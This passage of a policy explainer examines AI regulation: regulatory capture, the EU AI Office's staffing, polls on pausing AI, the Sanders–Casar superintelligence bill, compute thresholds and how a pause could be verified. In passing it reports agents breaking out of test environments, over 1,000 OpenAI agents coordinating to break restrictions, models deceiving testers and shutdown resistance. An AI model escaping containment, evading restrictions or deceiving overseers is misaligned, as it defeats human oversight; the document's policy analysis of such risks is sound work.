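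The bodies with the best access have no power to stop a release, and the one with that power has a small technical team. A government could combine access and power by letting a regulator appoint the embedded evaluators and act on what they find. The company could then no longer choose its own examiners or end their access after a bad report.

### Could the companies capture it?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises rather than the public. It seldom involves bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Part of the reason is that each company has far more at stake than any one member of the public. Suppose a lenient rule is worth $1 billion in total to five AI companies and costs 340 million Americans $2 billion. Each company gains $200 million on average, which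 could pay for many lobbyists, while each American loses about $6 and has little reason to follow the consultation.

Frontier AI is unusually exposed to this problem because so few companies have the expertise. Officials may depend on a developer to explain its own test results, and some will hope to work there later. The US Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing in a similar way, letting the company's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later criticised the conflicts of interest in that arrangement.

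Large developers may even welcome strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Verasight found that 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that weak federal standards could work like a moratorium by stopping states from passing stronger ones.

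Embedded evaluators are especially vulnerable to company influence because they share an office with the people they assess and need the company's permission to be there. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison is slightly awkward because a 2009 review by David Beim, a finance professor, found that the New York Federal Reserve's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, despite having legal powers that METR lacks.

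METR's early record is mixed. In November it criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how fast AI progress at the company was accelerating, which an evaluator captured by the company would be unlikely to do. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check. A public regulator with the right to see the evidence could at least judge whether the redactions were justified.

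Legislatures can make capture harder, though not impossible, by requiring officials to wait two years before joining a company they supervised, making the agency publish the reasons for its decisions, and protecting whistleblowers. The EU has begun adding safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a panel of 60 independent experts who support enforcement, and Mätzler mentions a channel for whistleblowers.

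The risk of regulatory capture is a strong argument against giving one agency sole authority. A captured agency could be worse than none if it reassured customers while blocking stricter state laws. If states and courts keep their own powers, a weak regulator does less damage, although companies then have to comply with more than one set of rules. Capture is a much weaker argument for having no regulator at all, since companies would then judge themselves.

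### Could it keep up?

One objection to an independent regulator is that officials will always know less than the companies, and the AI Office's first months give it some support. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models. The Commission told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

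A rough calculation gives a sense of how many models a team of 36 could review. Suppose a thorough review takes six specialists eight weeks, and 24 of the 36 do reviews while the rest write guidance and investigate incidents. The team could run four reviews at a time, or about 26 a year. If six developers each released an important model every two months, there would be 36 releases a year, and about ten would have to wait or go without a full review.

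The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027 across the AI Office's two enforcement units, which employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If 20 of those posts went to the evaluation unit and the same proportion of its staff did reviews, the unit could run six reviews at a time and complete about 39 a year, which would be just enough. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

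Regulators can also struggle to fill the posts they create. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed in December 2024. The Commission didn't announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the summer of 2026.

Still, a regulator doesn't need to know as much as a developer. It can require the developer to produce the evidence, concentrate on the most dangerous models, and hire outside specialists for subjects such as virology. A competent engineer reading the hypothetical agent's test logs could see that two escapes in a hundred runs needed an explanation, though designing a better agent would take far more expertise. The objection is stronger for dangers that no one knows how to measure, but the company's own staff may be guessing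 about those too.

Competent officials can also be too cautious, because people blame a regulator for approving a dangerous system but rarely notice when it delays a useful one. A deadline would help. For example, officials could have 60 days to decide and be required to give written reasons for any extension. The law would then have to specify what happens if they miss the deadline. Automatic approval would reward developers for overwhelming the agency with paperwork, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed agency stop a launch by doing nothing.

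## Does the public support a pause?

A pause would apply to every frontier developer, unlike a regulator's order against a single model. About two-thirds of Americans support a pause when a pollster asks only whether they support or oppose one. When slowing down is also an option, more people choose it than stopping, though about three in ten still want to stop.

### Polls that offer only a pause

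In the summer of 2025, 67% of American adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The pause would last until the country had stronger regulations. Another 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Verasight paid for the poll itself, so it had no campaign to promote. But it told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and gave no argument against it, such as the risk that China would take the lead. That may have added a few points to support, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, since supporters would outnumber opponents two to one even if everyone who was unsure had said no.

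The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, commissioned a survey in autumn 2025. The communications firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves that it is safe. It also reports that 64% said either that superhuman AI should wait for such proof or that nobody should ever develop it. As few as 28% of the sample may have given both responses.

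Respondents to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) got far more information before answering than Verasight's did. The firm described the technology, mentioned its supporters' hopes and its critics' warnings, and asked people to rate a list of benefits, including an end to scarcity, and a list of risks, including human extinction. This is fairer than presenting one side, though people who have just been weighing up extinction may answer more cautiously. The stated margin of error, ±2.2 points, is also too narrow because it doesn't account for weighting.

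Respondents could support more than one approach. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%, so at least 37% supported both. Regulating AI like medicines or like software was also more popular than pausing it. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both.

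A year later, Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with support at 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the proposal would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Respondents had to accept or reject both measures together, so the 68% doesn't measure support for either one alone.

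Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters on the subject again in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the pollster defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. If companies did build it, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control. The 58% is lower than the other figures but may be more reliable, because people's tendency to agree with pollsters can inflate support for a pause, whereas these voters had to say they were opposed.

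### When people can choose to slow down

In late September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults which of four options came closest to what they thought American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated," and 47% chose slowing down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or gave no answer.

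Although 77% want companies to slow down or stop, about six in ten of them chose slowing down, so it would be misleading to call the whole group supporters of a pause. A campaigner for a pause could accurately cite the 77%, and an opponent could accurately cite the 70% who did not choose stopping.

Other polls suggest the same preference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that when likely voters had to choose between a temporary ban and mandatory standards, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban.

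Many people who support a pause would probably accept a slowdown instead. Only 36% of Verasight's respondents strongly favoured the pause, and 31% somewhat favoured it. The 36% is close to the 30% who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, but the surveys took place more than a year apart, and neither can show whether the strongest supporters of a pause are the ones who would reject a slowdown.

People also want things from AI that a halt might delay. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. But 64% thought the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to. At least 47% therefore saw good reasons on both sides, and slowing down is an obvious compromise for them.

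### The questions side by side

| Date | Pollster or source | American sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July–4 August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose "a temporary pause" on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Support or oppose an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until there is proof of safety | 64% support |
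| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | Same 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI develop? Options included never, and only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 30% never, 34% only after confirmation |
| Published 9 September 2026 | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
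| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News | Americans | Views on the pace of AI development | Slow it but don't stop it |
| 24–27 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults | Which of four options "comes closest" to what US companies should do? | 30% stop until safety "can be evaluated", 47% slow down, 23% another option or no answer |
| Late September 2026 | Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

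### Why the figures differ

None of these questions proposed halting all AI, and the level of AI at which a halt would begin varied widely. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives the best evidence on how much that level matters, because it asked the same people about two levels. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% said to wait until it is safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said never and 34% said to wait. The share who would rule it out for good was therefore nearly twice as high for superhuman AI, but the total who wanted at least a halt rose only from 57% to 64%.

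Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", a phrase that could cover chatbots people already use. Bryson Gillette found that 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly. Stopping a hypothetical machine is easier to support than stopping the next version of a useful tool, so this wording may have led some people to favour slowing development rather than stopping it.

The length of the halt also differs, although recent pollsters have mostly not specified it. One respondent might take "temporary" to mean six months and another ten years. The Sanders–Casar proposal has both a temporary and a permanent part, and a voter could easily have remembered only one when answering.

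The condition for ending a pause can matter more than the word "temporary". Under Verasight's wording, Congress could end the pause by passing stronger regulations, perhaps within months. A condition requiring proof of safety would be much harder to meet. Quinnipiac's condition, that safety "can be evaluated", is between these in difficulty. Read literally, it would allow companies to resume work once good tests exist, even if their models hadn't passed any. Most respondents probably didn't read it that literally, and may have assumed that a model would have to be safe.

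Pollsters also differed on who would impose the halt. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, which leaves room for a voluntary agreement. Data for Progress asked about legislation, and Verasight didn't say who would be responsible. The poll about legislation found the most support, even though many Americans doubt that the federal government can regulate AI well.

The yes-or-no polls about a pause differ on nearly all of these points, yet their results all fall between 64% and 68%. Respondents were probably reacting more to the general idea of a halt than to its terms. Results changed most when a milder option was added.

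### When a pause is a ban

A law that forbids firms to build superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe would initially stop the same work as an outright ban. The two laws would differ only if scientists later agreed that the technology was safe. The conditional law would then lapse, while the ban would stay until Congress repealed it.

So "pause until safe" and "ban" can describe the same rule, at least for now. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence. This would count as a pause by most pollsters' definition, because it would end if there were strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely.

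The overlap makes headlines unreliable. A journalist could accurately report from the survey on superhuman AI that 30% want a permanent ban, that 34% want a pause, or that 64% want to prohibit the technology for now. The Future of Life Institute described the 64% as a consensus that superhuman AI should wait for scientific agreement, but nearly half of those people had said it should never be developed. They might not accept scientific agreement as a reason to resume.

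In 2026, 58% of voters opposed building superintelligence, while a year earlier only 30% of adults had said superhuman AI should never be built. This is poor evidence that support for a permanent ban nearly doubled, because people who want companies to wait for proof of safety would probably also oppose building it now. The 58% is much closer to the 64% of adults in 2025 who said either that it should never be built or that companies should wait for that proof.

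Public support could depend on whether a poll asks about a "pause" or a "ban". "Pause" suggests that work will resume, while "ban" sounds final and may put off people who would accept the same rule under a gentler name. A pollster could measure the effect by describing the same rule to everyone and randomly varying whether it is called a pause or a ban.

### Has support grown since 2023?

Polling on a pause picked up in the spring of 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. YouGov asked about the idea using three different wordings and found that 58% to 61% supported it and 19% to 23% opposed it.

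Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 adults that April. It estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause, 25% would oppose one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. The researchers deliberately softened the case for the pause by telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one YouGov wording had mentioned more than 1,000, and by adding a short argument from leaders who disagreed.

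The softer wording may explain part of the gap, as the researchers suggested. But one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing statement, and support was still 60%. The samples differed too. Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, an opt-in platform, and used a statistical model to estimate the views of the whole population.

The polls can't establish that support for a pause has risen since 2023, because none of the later ones repeated a question from that year. They also changed the level of AI, the length of the pause and the condition for ending it. The 67% and 68% found in 2025 and 2026 are 16 to 17 points above Rethink Priorities' early 51%, but only 6 to 10 points above YouGov's figures from the same month as that poll. That smaller difference is about the size of the gap between YouGov and Rethink Priorities, which asked about nearly the same proposal at nearly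 the same time.

Changes in support for a permanent ban are even harder to trace. In 2023, Rethink Priorities thought more extreme positions might have little mass appeal, but it didn't ask about a permanent ban. Two and a half years later, three in ten adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. That is a large minority for such a drastic position, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

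Polls on slowing down don't show a clear rise in support either. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov in which 72% preferred to slow development, and an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% did. In a December 2025 Fox News poll reported by Balara, eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. The 80% is higher, but a voter could favour careful development and still oppose any delay.

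Poll results on whether AI is moving too fast varied widely in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63% in February. TechRadar reported that it was 71% in a May YouGov poll for *The Economist*. It was half of registered voters in the September poll that Gold described, and 64% of adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Differences in wording and sampling are a much more likely explanation for the drop of about 20 points between May and September than a real fall in concern, because researchers were resigning and warning of catastrophe at the time.

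How surveys treat unsure respondents can also change the comparison. In Pew Research Center's survey, 63% thought the pace too fast, 19% about right and 2% too slow, while 16% were not sure. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% said "too fast" in the later Associated Press and NORC poll, and their figures leave only about 1% without an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in the later poll said "too fast".

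Quinnipiac provides the clearest example of a question repeated with identical wording, but it asked about regulation, not a pause. The share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). If each poll had a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 5 points (3.5 × √2), so the rise is barely larger than chance could explain. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education changed more clearly, rising from 54% to 64% over the same period.

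Fear of human extinction from AI hasn't risen steadily. In 2023, 46% told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In another YouGov poll in March 2025, 37% said they were concerned. Quinnipiac found a far higher figure, 73%, in September 2026, but it asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is a weaker claim.

More Americans have supported a pause than opposed one since the first month of polling. The polls can't show whether the hacking incidents and resignations of 2026 won over many more people. Verasight's question would be good to repeat because its wording is public, it lets people say they are not sure, and it was first asked a year before those events.

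## What would a pause demand of firms and governments?

To pass a pause, Congress would have to decide which computers must stop, a question voters can leave open when they support one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders–Casar proposal that about two-thirds of likely voters supported, shows how many decisions a pause involves.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also place a temporary halt on other advanced AI, covering systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. The halt would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is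 fully staffed and has set clear rules.

After the halt, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell an advanced system. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

*Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, by Sanders and Casar, describes a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company.

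Unless Congress tightens its definitions, the permanent ban could cover products that people use now. According to the sponsors' summary, it includes systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models already match skilled people at many tasks, so a developer and a prosecutor could reasonably disagree about whether one of them qualifies. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to deceive humans. Models have already deceived people in tests.

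Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September, when it still had no number. Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities might give it a hearing, but it would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto it.

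### Six decisions

| Decision | The bill's answer | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Development of advanced AI | A finished model can still improve through further training |
| Where the threshold lies | 10²⁵ training operations | Training becomes more efficient every year |
| Who checks | A new department with expert advisers | The halt starts before the department has staff |
| What the penalty is | Up to 20 years in prison, and dissolution for companies | Juries may hesitate to impose it for a borderline breach |
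| What ends the halt | A fully staffed department with clear rules | Politicians control both hiring and rule-making |
| What happens abroad | The US seeks agreements and uses export controls | Other governments may refuse |

The hypothetical firm whose agent broke out of its test environment would have to stop training a successor above the threshold. It is less clear whether the firm could keep training the existing agent to book hospital appointments better, since the same methods could make the agent better at hacking. The firm might also use its existing model to write training material for a smaller one, which could gain much of the larger model's ability even though its own training stayed below 10²⁵ operations. A pause would not cover this if its threshold applied only to the final training run.

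The new department could meet the condition for ending the pause without showing that any model is safe, but it would need time to hire staff and write rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and many of its main rules came later. A president could shorten the pause by filling posts quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts vacant. Congress could limit both tactics by listing the rules the department must write and setting a date on which the pause ends unless Congress renews it.

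### Why the threshold goes out of date

Counting operations is attractive because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. But the count measures effort rather than ability, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less effort. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a model needs C₀ operations today, an equally capable one needs this many after t years:

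C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ

The number of chips falls with it. The figures below assume a 100-day training run on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, but achieve 40% of that in practice.

| When training starts | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | About 29,000 |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 4,800 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 800 |

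A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would drop below the bill's threshold after about 15 months. If efficiency only tripled each year, this would take about 25 months. A pause might slow efficiency gains, because developers learn some of their methods from very large training runs, but they could still run smaller experiments below the threshold.

Some frontier models are already closer to the threshold than outsiders assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53, which applies above 10²⁶, would therefore seem to miss most of them. The Sanders–Casar threshold is ten times lower and would catch more. But if one of these models took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could build its equal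 with 10²⁵ a year later, about when the new department might open.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more computing power. That makes the problem less urgent for the largest models, though efficiency gains would bring them below the threshold too.

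LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, expects that lawmakers will need to update such thresholds as technology advances. Dividing the bill's threshold by six every year would keep pace with Ho and colleagues' estimate, but after three years it would be about 4.6 × 10²² operations. Thirteen H100s could reach that in 100 days, so the department would be policing university laboratories. A better rule might use the operation count only to decide who must report, and require models to be tested during training and stopped if they show dangerous abilities. But that rule would depend on safety tests, whose weaknesses a simple limit on computing avoids.

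### How to check that firms have stopped

Inspectors could start with chips, because a few companies design and manufacture nearly all the advanced ones. The law could require manufacturers to register each chip's buyer and owners to report resales. A register would show who has the chips but not what they are computing, and it would miss smuggled chips.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. An earlier Senate bill, published by GovInfo, covered data centres with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. But only 2,900 of those chips could reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and they would draw roughly 4 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres can supply. Inspectors enforcing a pause at that threshold would therefore have to check much smaller sites than the earlier bill covered.

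Records can show what the chips are doing. A developer could declare how much of its computing goes to customers, experiments and training, and inspectors could compare the declaration with electricity bills and the computers' own logs. The accounts would need to be precise, because at a site with 100,000 chips, an unexplained 3% of capacity over 100 days would be enough for a prohibited run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee AI agents. Under a pause, inspectors would need the right to verify such figures.

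Even with access, inspectors couldn't answer every question. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and the company's own researchers were uncertain about it too. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up research, which is harder to judge than whether a training run took place. But an inspector would face a similar problem in deciding whether an experiment was an ordinary product improvement or part of a prohibited project.

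Whistleblowers can explain what the records leave out, such as why a team split one large job into ten small ones. They need a confidential channel, protection from dismissal and perhaps a share of any fine. A secret project would be risky for a company if dozens of engineers knew about it, but fewer people may need to know as AI does more of the research.

### Is a pause worth it?

Supporters want developers to learn to supervise the systems they have before building stronger ones. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got access to the internet in July and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The incident is good evidence that one company monitored its agents poorly, but much weaker evidence that the next generation would cause a catastrophe. Some researchers who fear a catastrophe also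 consider the risk from present models low. But Congress can end a pause that proves unnecessary, whereas nobody could reverse the worst disasters.

Supporters also cite competition as a reason for a pause. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, argued in Common Dreams that OpenAI and Anthropic won't slow down while they have to compete for market share. If a law stops every developer in the country at once, none of them loses ground to a domestic rival. Such a law also works when tests are unreliable, because officials don't have to decide which models are safe, but it stops harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

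Opponents worry most about China. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept up their pace, a six-month American halt would let them catch up, and a longer one could put them ahead. Supporters can reply that there is no benefit in being first to build something uncontrollable. They can also cite Trump's statement that the United States leads China "by a lot", since a country with a large lead could pause briefly and stay ahead. Chinese companies also learn from American models, and would probably slow somewhat without new ones to study. These replies are fairly convincing for a pause of a few months, but for a halt with no fixed end they depend on an agreement with China or on export controls that work.

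A pause would also delay benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. A year's delay would then mean 100,000 more deaths. If the pause lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by just 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives on average. The comparison depends almost entirely on how much a pause would lower that risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate of this. If it didn't lower the risk at all, the delay would lead to those extra deaths without saving anyone. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs", so some medical research could continue with existing or smaller models.

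Work could also speed up abruptly when the pause ends. If each year developers doubled their stock of chips and algorithms improved sixfold, a two-year pause would end with 144 times as much effective computing power (2² × 6²). A company could jump several generations in one training run, with no chance to learn from the models in between. The 144-fold figure is probably too high, because investors would buy fewer chips if companies couldn't use them for the largest training runs. The department could also control the restart. If it allowed each new model only three times the effective computing power of the last, developers would need five steps to use up the increase, with a safety review after each.

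Some critics fear that a pause would concentrate power. Companies with strong models would keep selling them while newcomers waited for permission to catch up. The department would decide who could build the most important technology of the period, and the president could dismiss its head. But power may also become concentrated without a pause. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former Google DeepMind scientist, wrote in a public post that he had refused jobs at other AI companies because of "the concentration of power these labs represent", Common Dreams reported. The danger from government is serious enough that Congress should make the department's emergency powers expire.

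### A pause across borders

American law cannot stop training runs in other countries, so the bill tells the new department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause until such an agreement exists. Waiting would protect the American lead, but it would also let any major power prevent a pause by refusing to negotiate.

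*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of training, track chips, check how others use them, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating on the agreement easier to hide. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

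Arms control offers a partial precedent. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. AI is harder to inspect because the same chips can serve customers and train a prohibited model on the same day. Inspectors would need regular access to records that each government considers secret, and small violations would become more valuable every year as training became more efficient. A ban on research might slow those gains, but officials would find compliance harder to verify than the location of a data centre.

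Talks drew some political interest. Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in the week that Sanders and Casar released the bill, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Trump, however, described AI as a race that the United States intended to keep winning. An agreement to share information about accidents seems more achievable at first than a halt, and would give the two governments some practice at checking each other's statements.

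### Can companies pause on their own?

Companies can pause without a new law, and several have promised to do so under certain conditions. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a system became too dangerous to operate without adequate safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

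A company can delay one product and continue developing the next. OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision suggests that a company will sometimes put internal test results ahead of a launch date. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so this was not the kind of halt that pollsters have asked about.

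Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If they mean it, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Two companies could both prefer a joint pause and still keep racing because neither can see whether the other has stopped, so outside inspection would help them even without fines.

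Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. It would reflect improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which a count of operations would not. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

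Under Pachocki's plan, each company would make its own commitment, which may reduce the legal risk because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements, preferably one that requires companies to publish the terms. Casar objected that voluntary promises based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", and Anthropic's change of policy supports his objection.

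### Asking a court for a halt

Opponents of frontier development have also tried to halt it without Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

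California courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice before it causes further harm. A private plaintiff normally has to show that it has already lost money or property because of the practice. An organisation can sometimes count the money it spent countering the practice. The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the companies know about the danger, but not that building a model is unlawful. The companies can also argue that elected legislators should decide whether to stop an industry.

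Even a sympathetic judge would have to make the same six decisions as Congress, without a technical department to help. An order to pause would need a definition of "most advanced", a way to check compliance and a condition for lifting it. The judge could appoint an outside expert to supervise. The order would bind only the defendants and those acting with them, so other American developers and Chinese companies could continue development. A narrower order, such as one against releasing a particular model until the developer fixes a known fault, would be easier to justify and enforce, but much closer to a safety standard than to a pause.

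## Do the preferences hold when options compete and costs are named?

The order of preference mostly holds. American voters prefer binding safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI, and prefer that ban to no regulation. But support for a single policy can change by almost 20 points depending on the alternative offered, and pollsters have usually named only vague costs. Very few Americans decide their vote based on AI.

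### Three choices and one ranking

The clearest evidence comes from three forced choices in the AI Policy Institute's survey of likely voters in June 2026.

| Choice | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | 17% | 19% |

The ban is effectively a pause because it would outlaw building systems more powerful than today's until research proved they would be safe.

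These results put standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Majority preferences don't always produce a consistent ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one voter ranks standards first, then a ban, then no regulation. A second ranks a ban first, then no regulation, then standards, and a third ranks no regulation first, then standards, then a ban. Two of the three prefer standards to a ban, two prefer a ban to no regulation, and two prefer no regulation to standards, so every option loses to another. The June poll has no such cycle because standards beat both alternatives.

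Most voters who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was standards, so at least 42% of voters, or two-thirds of the ban's initial supporters, chose it only in the first case.

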